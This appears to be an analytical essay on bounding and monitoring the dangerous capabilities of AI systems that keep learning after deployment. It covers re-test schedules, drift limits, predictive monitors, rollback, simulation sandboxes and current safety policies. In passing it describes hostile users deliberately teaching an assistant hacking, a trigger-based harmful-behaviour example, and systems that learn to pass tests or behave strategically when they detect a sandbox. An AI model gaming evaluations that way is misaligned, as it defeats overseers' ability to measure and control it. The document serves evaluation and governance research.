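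METR's reason for treating the benchmark as an upper limit is weaker for a system that learns after deployment. The agents it tested did worse in real settings partly because those settings were messier than the tests, but a deployed system gets months of practice in them. The gap between benchmark and real-world performance, which made the test conservative at release, could therefore shrink even if the benchmark score never changed.

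### Whether the bound would be uselessly high

The opposite worry is that a fine-tuning test will put every bound near 100%, because enough data can teach a model almost anything. Training a model on a billion tokens of virology papers would probably raise its score on a virology exam, even if its pretraining data had included the same papers. An evaluator who trained a model on that much material for every dangerous skill might learn only that large models learn well when given enough data.

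Fine-tuning can teach a model the ability it is meant to reveal. Clymer thinks that even GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appeared in its prompt. That would show only that the training had worked. He describes how developers can draw the training and test tasks from different sources, so that fine-tuning brings out an ability without teaching it. Avoiding teaching is reasonable when testing a frozen model that would never otherwise learn the ability. But if a system keeps learning, part of the danger is what it could be taught, so the evaluator should include teaching in the test as long as the deployment could supply the same lessons.

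That condition is the best answer to the objection. If CodeBot learns only from its customers' software projects, its bound doesn't have to allow for a billion tokens of virology. The EU's AI code of practice already contains something similar. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires developers who sign it to match their elicitation to both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

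A deployment could contain anything a hostile user might put into it. If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each customer, each customer controls everything the assistant learns in that memory. A user who wanted a hacking assistant could make all 12,500 of a year's tasks relevant to hacking, instead of about a dozen. In the pooled system, ten such users out of 10,000 would contribute 125,000 hostile episodes a year, as many as legitimate users' hacking-related work was assumed to supply.

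Excluding implausible data therefore helps most with bounding how much the single-user product will learn and what the pooled product will learn. Evaluators of the single-user product can fine-tune on 12,500 of the most harmful examples they can find. Evaluators of the pooled product can start from typical use and add an allowance for attackers, but they still have to extrapolate a long way.

### Safety margins and compute-equivalent gains

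Developers have usually dealt with future improvement by leaving a safety margin. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the model reached the danger threshold if it passed half the tasks. This rule triggers precautions before the model is reliably dangerous, but the percentages don't show how much later learning the margin allows for.

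Davidson and colleagues tried to put improvements made after pretraining on a common scale. They reviewed techniques such as fine-tuning on better data, giving a model tools, and choosing the best of many answers. For each, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = *C*′/*C*,

where *C* is the training compute of the improved model and *C*′ is the compute that an unimproved model would need to match its score. In one case, 200 times more compute raised a maths score by 20 points, while a better way of training the model that checked the answers raised it by about 8. If the score rises evenly with the logarithm of compute, the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

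Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5 and some were above 20, although the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original compute. A developer could use these figures to set a safety margin, for instance by assuming its model had been trained with 20 times the compute. But a high CEG can also mean that more compute barely helps with that task. The same method gave one combination of techniques a CEG of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, which shows that a straight-line assumption can be badly wrong. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results and had little confidence in the individual estimates.

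METR made a more direct measurement in March 2024, using GPT-4 and 195 fairly easy agent tasks. The pretrained model succeeded 5% of the time, and OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to choose among possible actions. This brought the rate to 38%, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The result suggested that outsiders can't easily make a model much better once its developer has trained it well. However, METR still expected substantial room for improvement, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and the tasks weren't especially dangerous.

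Neither study followed a system as it accumulated experience, so a margin based on them might be much too small for continual learning. Suppose a developer leaves a margin of 10 percentage points, and the success rate rises by a fixed number of points each time the learning volume doubles. The table shows the largest gain per doubling that would stay within this margin.

| Who the system learns from | Extrapolation factor | Doublings | Largest gain per doubling |
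|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 1.25 | 0.3 | 31 points |
| CodeBot's security researchers | 9 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| An organisation of 200 | 250 | 8.0 | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 users, pooled | 12,500 | 13.6 | 0.7 points |

The same 10-point margin is generous for the single user but far too small for the pooled system, unless that system learns very slowly. The margin therefore needs to depend on the deployed volume and a measured rate of learning, so the evaluator is again extrapolating a curve.

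Two researchers identified only as Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to extrapolate the CEG estimates over time. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that new experiments were needed. Developers' policies were still vague on the subject in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for how it accounted for improvements after training. The developer mentioned a "safety buffer", and the reviewers asked which improvements and forecasts it had used to decide that the buffer was wide enough.

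### METR's dated projection

METR's 2025 report replaced the general margin with a projection for a particular date. It used the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the central estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR resampled its data many times. Each time, it estimated the model's horizon and how quickly OpenAI's models had been improving, then projected that growth forward. It added 60 days of growth in case OpenAI had a similar model before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the central estimate. Because other reasonable methods could give higher figures, METR used 20 hours as its upper bound. It argued that even a 20-hour horizon was too low for a model to speed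 up AI research tenfold or to survive and spread without human help, the two dangers it was considering.

METR's projection is closer to a proper upper bound than a fixed margin is, because it has a date, a percentile and a stated level of danger to compare it with. It is conditional on no major algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute interrupting the trend. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified, and it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

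There were also few direct measurements of how long people take on the longest tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the growth trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. Checking an extrapolated bound afterwards requires measurements of later models, but METR warns that it may skip some releases on the page where it publishes these measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

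METR could make the projection because it had several years of results from successive models. CodeBot's evaluators would need similar results from assistants that kept learning after release. Nobody seems to have published a record of how much data each such assistant had learned from and how its hacking score had changed.

### The best scores that anyone has reached

Another way to estimate a ceiling is to look at what other people have achieved with similar models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected results from about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others on six benchmarks. Most of the models had been trained further after pretraining, by many different methods. For each level of pretraining compute, the paper estimates the score that 98% of the models stay below, which it calls a capability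 boundary.

Their formula for the boundary is

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *Hσ*(*a* + *bz*),

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute and *σ* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The other letters are fitted constants, with *y*₀ as the lowest score and *y*₀ + *H* as the highest. The fitting method penalises a boundary 49 times more for being a point below a model's score than for being a point above it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data. At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute, the estimated boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard maths problems.

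An evaluator could compare a system's fine-tuned score with the boundary for its pretraining compute. A score far below the boundary would strongly suggest that the evaluator had not found the best way to train the system. The comparison also draws on the work of thousands of other people, which no single evaluator could repeat.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries lasted by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is good for planning but less reassuring for safety, because an error of two points could double the share above the boundary from the intended 2% to 4%. Zhang and colleagues also limited the test to levels of compute that appeared in both periods, to avoid extrapolation.

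Hard maths was the main exception, and its boundary kept rising. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated maths boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. The early maths boundary would have been about 90 points too low as a ceiling for models of that size, because people later found much better ways to train them.

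Hacking may be more like maths than like a knowledge test, since a model can practise it and a program can often check whether an attack worked. Zhang and colleagues warn that new ways of training could push scores above the existing boundary, and a system that learns continually from its users could amount to one. Counting the compute it uses after release would not correct for this, because Davidson and colleagues found that a little well-chosen fine-tuning could help a model as much as a severalfold increase in pretraining compute. The six benchmarks also don't include hacking or weapons design. An evaluator would need results from many models that people had seriously tried to make dangerous to set a boundary for those skills, and developers have good reasons not to train or publish them.

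## Can deployed learning be kept within the range that was tested?

A developer can stop a system from learning beyond the tested range until the next test, instead of trying to test as far ahead as the system might learn. If forecasts hold for a fourfold increase in data, seven tests would cover the pooled coding assistant's first year, one before release and six after. That seems manageable, and it is probably the most practical response to a large extrapolation factor. But this schedule limits only how much the system learns, so a few hundred good examples could still unlock a dangerous skill between tests. A product that learns separately for each user also has far too many versions to test one by one.

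### Capping the amount of learning

With a cap, the system stops updating after a set number of episodes and serves users in its current state until evaluators have tested it again. A developer that releases updates as separate checkpoints, as Cursor does, could hold back the next one. In a memory-based product, the cap could limit the number of new notes.

With an episode cap alone, the system could still train on the same 40,000 episodes many times, or its users could start giving it much longer tasks, so the developer would also need to cap tokens, compute and time. The cap would also hurt the developer commercially, because training would pause for testing. Cursor's Tab went through 12 to 16 training steps a day, so a week's pause would skip roughly 84 to 112 of them.

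A developer could instead filter out the episodes that look dangerous and let the system learn from the rest. In the earlier example, the pooled assistant encountered 125,000 episodes relevant to hacking in a year. A filter that caught 99% of them would still let 1,250 through. It would also leave in any ordinary debugging practice that made hacking easier to learn.

### Limiting drift from the tested version

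In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A model that exceeded that distance would automatically go back for testing. Unlike a cap, this would let harmless learning continue as long as the model changed little. Barez says that none of his proposals is fully developed, and the hardest part of this one may be choosing what distance to measure.

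The distance between the old and new weights is easy to calculate, but it poorly predicts how much a model's capabilities have changed. Morris and colleagues raised a model's maths score by 15 points by training only 13 parameters. Learning a customer's coding style, on the other hand, might change millions of weights and be harmless. If a system learned by taking notes, the distance would be zero however much it learned, because its weights wouldn't change.

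A better choice would be to compare the two versions' behaviour on a fixed set of prompts. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*₀(*y*) ln(*p*₀(*y*)/*p*ₜ(*y*)),

where *p*₀(*y*) and *p*ₜ(*y*) are the probabilities that the tested and current versions give to outcome *y*. If the chance of producing a working exploit rises from 10% to 30%, *D* is about 0.12 nats for that prompt. But if only one prompt in 1,000 asks for an exploit and nothing else changes, the average is about 0.0001 nats, which would be easy to miss. The developer therefore has to include plenty of dangerous tasks and look at them separately. At that point, the drift limit is really a short capability test that runs often.

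Barez is more hopeful about looking inside the model. If researchers knew, say, which 50 internal features made it refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every batch of updates and might catch a change before it showed in the model's behaviour. He acknowledges that researchers don't yet have mature tools for tracking such features as a model learns. The method also seems better suited to detecting the loss of a safeguard than the gain of a skill, because a skill the model hasn't learned yet may have no features to watch.

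### Gates, monitors and rollback

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose gated adaptation, which caps the experience a system can accumulate at the point where forecasts stop being reliable. They also propose circuit-breakers, which pause learning or roll it back when the system becomes hard to predict or heads towards behaviour that nobody has studied.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest triggering a circuit-breaker with a predictive monitor, a separate model that forecasts the system's later capabilities from its current state and upcoming inputs. Developers could train the monitor on recorded learning histories, and would want its probabilities to be well calibrated, so that when it forecasts a 5% chance of crossing a danger level, this happens about one time in 20. The working example they cite predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context, which is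 much easier than predicting months of weight updates. A monitor would also be least reliable when the system learned something unlike anything in the recorded histories.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint or memory can remove a dangerous skill, but it can't undo an attack or take back an exploit that a user has already copied. The same users will probably bring the same kind of work afterwards, so the system may learn the skill again. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous version, and the developer rolls back and resumes learning every time a version fails. If the system becomes dangerous again each time and the test errors are independent, the chance that a dangerous version passes within five tests is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The developer would need to change what the system learns from before resuming.

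Developers could also choose a learning rule that makes long forecasts easier. One option that Pacchiardi and colleagues mention is a contractive rule, which brings any two copies closer together when both receive the same input. If *f* is the update, *z* and *z*′ are the copies' states and *x* is the input, this means

|*f*(*z*, *x*) − *f*(*z*′, *x*)| ≤ *c*|*z* − *z*′|, with *c* < 1.

With *c* = 0.9, at most about 0.5% of an initial difference remains after 50 updates. If the copies start out identical but receive different inputs that push them apart by at most *d* per update, the gap never exceeds *d*/(1 − *c*), or 10*d*. That would rule out the runaway sensitivity to small differences that makes weather hard to forecast.

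However, the effect of any single experience fades just as quickly, so a strongly contractive system forgets most of what it learns. Raising *c* to 0.999 makes it remember much longer but allows a gap of 1,000*d*. Since people want continual learning so that a product remembers things, developers would be under pressure to choose a high *c*. Even a small gap between states could produce a large difference in skill, as with the 13 parameters.

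### Rehearsing the deployment

Another way to cap learning is to run the system through a long simulated deployment, then let the deployed system learn only as much as it did in the simulation. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the simulated environment a trajectory elicitation sandbox. Evaluators run several copies of the system through long learning histories in parallel. They can script the inputs, use simulated users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose some of its own inputs. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections.

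Evaluators switch off learning at regular intervals, test the system's capabilities and inclinations, and then switch learning back on. This shows how its abilities change. Barez points out that a system under constant evaluation could learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safe, and switching off learning during the tests partly addresses this problem. Evaluators of a deployed product could similarly test a copy and then delete it.

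For the single user's assistant, a simulated year would be 12,500 episodes. At the earlier estimate of $10 an episode, 100 such histories would cost $12.5 million. At 10 cents an episode, they would cost $125,000. The histories can run in parallel, but the episodes within each have to run in order. If each episode took ten minutes, a simulated year would take 87 days. That delay might be tolerable for a major release, but simulating the pooled assistant's 125 million episodes would be infeasible.

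A simulation also can't include a software flaw that nobody has discovered yet, and its users may be duller or better behaved than real ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the system might behave strategically if it realises that it is in a sandbox. And, as with any trial runs, even if every simulated run stayed safe, the deployed system could still end up in a dangerous state.

### Seven tests in a year

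In an essay for Redwood Research, Clymer divides a changing deployment into periods. At the start of each period, evaluators test the system under fixed conditions that are at least as dangerous as the current ones, and they test again as conditions change. He mainly has in mind improvements from outside the system, such as better training methods. If the system itself is learning, evaluators have to allow for what it will be able to do by the end of the period, so each period should be no longer than they can reliably forecast.

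If forecasts hold for a factor *g* and the total extrapolation factor is *F*, the number of tests, including the one before release, is

*n* = ln *F*/ln *g*, rounded up.

With *g* = 4 and *F* = 12,500, this gives 6.8, so the developer needs seven tests. It would need 14 if forecasts held only for a doubling, and five if they held for a factor of ten. Researchers have shown comparable forecasts to hold for roughly a fourfold increase at most, and they did so on frozen models, so *g* = 4 is an assumption here.

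The table gives the schedule for the pooled assistant, which handles 500,000 episodes per eight-hour working day.

| Test | Episodes learned from | Working time since release | Forecast covers up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 10,000 (evaluators' copy) | 0 | 40,000 |
| First re-test | 40,000 | 38 minutes | 160,000 |
| Second re-test | 160,000 | 2.6 hours | 640,000 |
| Third re-test | 640,000 | 1.3 days | 2.6 million |
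| Fourth re-test | 2.6 million | 5.1 days | 10 million |
| Fifth re-test | 10 million | 20 days | 41 million |
| Sixth re-test | 41 million | 82 days | 164 million |

Three of the six re-tests fall within the first two days, so learning has to pause while evaluators work. If learning continued during the first five-day re-test, the system would go from 40,000 episodes to about 2.5 million, a factor of 64. Pausing for all six tests would add only 30 working days to the year. By the sixth re-test, pausing makes little difference, because five more days of learning add only 6% to the episode total.

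From the first re-test onwards, evaluators would measure what the deployed system had learned, so they would rely less on their own fine-tuning as a stand-in. They would also find out whether the previous forecast had held. After a few products had been re-tested this way, developers would have some of the track record that is now missing.

The long gap at the end is less reassuring, because the forecast made at the sixth re-test has to last for the remaining 168 working days, or about eight months. If it failed in the first week, people might not notice until the following year. A sensible schedule would therefore also set a maximum time between tests, perhaps a month.

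### A few hundred examples between two tests

The fourfold schedule assumes that capability grows gradually, so it doesn't account for a skill that is unlocked suddenly. If one task in 1,000 is relevant to hacking, the pooled assistant handles 500 relevant tasks a day. The developer would have to test it every 4.8 working hours, or about 417 times a year, to keep the number of relevant tasks between tests to 300 or fewer. Even that might not be often enough, because in the password experiments a single good demonstration often recovered most of a hidden skill.

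Evaluators can reduce this risk by fine-tuning a copy on excellent demonstrations at every re-test. If a skill is already latent, the copy should reveal it before users do. The remaining danger is that a skill becomes easy to unlock after one test and somebody unlocks it before the next. This could happen if the system learned a closely related skill from ordinary work, as in the experiments Donoway and colleagues describe.

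It would help to record how many demonstrations the system needs to learn each dangerous skill. If learning to write exploits took 10,000 demonstrations at one test and 1,000 at the next, the developer should shorten the period before the following test, even if the ordinary score hadn't changed. No published study appears to have tracked this number in a system that keeps learning.

### A separate version for every user

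An assistant that learns from only one user would rarely need another test. At 12,500 episodes a year, it would take more than three years to reach the first re-test, at 40,000 episodes. But a developer with 10,000 customers would have 10,000 different assistants to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that developers should ideally test a system after every adaptation, but they consider this infeasible when the system changes often and differently for each user.

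Testing a random sample would reveal common problems but not rare ones. If ten of the 10,000 assistants had become dangerous, evaluators would have to test about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would do better to start with the assistants whose users do a lot of security work, though that means inspecting what customers have taught their assistants.

The schedule also becomes hard to keep if each customer runs 20 agents with a shared memory, as in the earlier example. Each account would then reach 40,000 episodes after 40 working days and 160,000 after 160, so 10,000 accounts would need 20,000 re-tests a year, which would have to be automated.

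Clymer's approach also requires the software to stay secure on the developer's servers, so that the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that personalised models might instead run on users' own computers. A developer could still build a cap into such a model, but would have difficulty enforcing it or rolling back a copy it couldn't reach.

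### What current rules require

Anthropic has tried several triggers for re-testing in its voluntary safety policy. The first version, from September 2023, set a three-month interval and a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for further growth. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that one round of tests finished three days late and that it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admits that it could not make confident predictions for the buffer with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. A developer therefore had trouble justifying a sixfold margin even for frozen models.

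Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if automated tests showed an improvement equivalent to a fourfold increase in "effective compute". This measure combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both makes a ninefold increase. The policy also required an assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure the effect of these improvements.

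These triggers applied to existing models as well as new ones, so the fourfold rule could have caught a system that improved in use, but only if someone had run the automated tests. The six-month rule seems to have been about advances in technique, not what a model had learned from its users. In six months, the pooled assistant would learn from 62.5 million episodes, more than 6,000 times as many as its evaluators used.

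Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 with Version 3.0. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis. The timing rules no longer include a compute multiple.

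Neither version's triggers mention learning during use. A continually learning product would appear in each Risk Report, but the policy doesn't say how much it may learn between reports, or whether gradual improvement counts as deploying a new model. Five of the pooled assistant's six re-tests would be due before the earliest regular report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the extra transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

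The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). Its developer then has to evaluate the model, manage the risks and monitor incidents. Under a separate indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

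Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that fine-tuning count towards the US compute threshold, set by an executive order that has since been revoked, if it used more than 15% of the original compute. They chose 15% because fine-tuning begins to produce a statistically significant gain in general performance, of about 2%, at around that level. But they note that fine-tuning can affect narrow tasks much more, and hacking is a fairly narrow task.

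As a rough illustration, suppose a model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and then learned from 3.5 trillion a year after deployment, at the same compute per token. The added learning would pass 15% of the original compute after nearly eight months and a third after about 17 months. Learning from 300 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would use about 0.000002%. A compute threshold can identify a heavily retrained model, but it would miss the small amount of learning that might unlock a skill.

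None of these thresholds specifically addresses learning from users. Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning would make compute thresholds and pre-release audits less reliable, and that regulators might respond by monitoring individual versions or by controlling how developers let their models change. Continuous monitoring could invade users' privacy. Controlling how models change would be closer to a legal cap on learning. But Pacchiardi and colleagues' safeguards are voluntary, and their paper leaves connecting them to regulation for future work.
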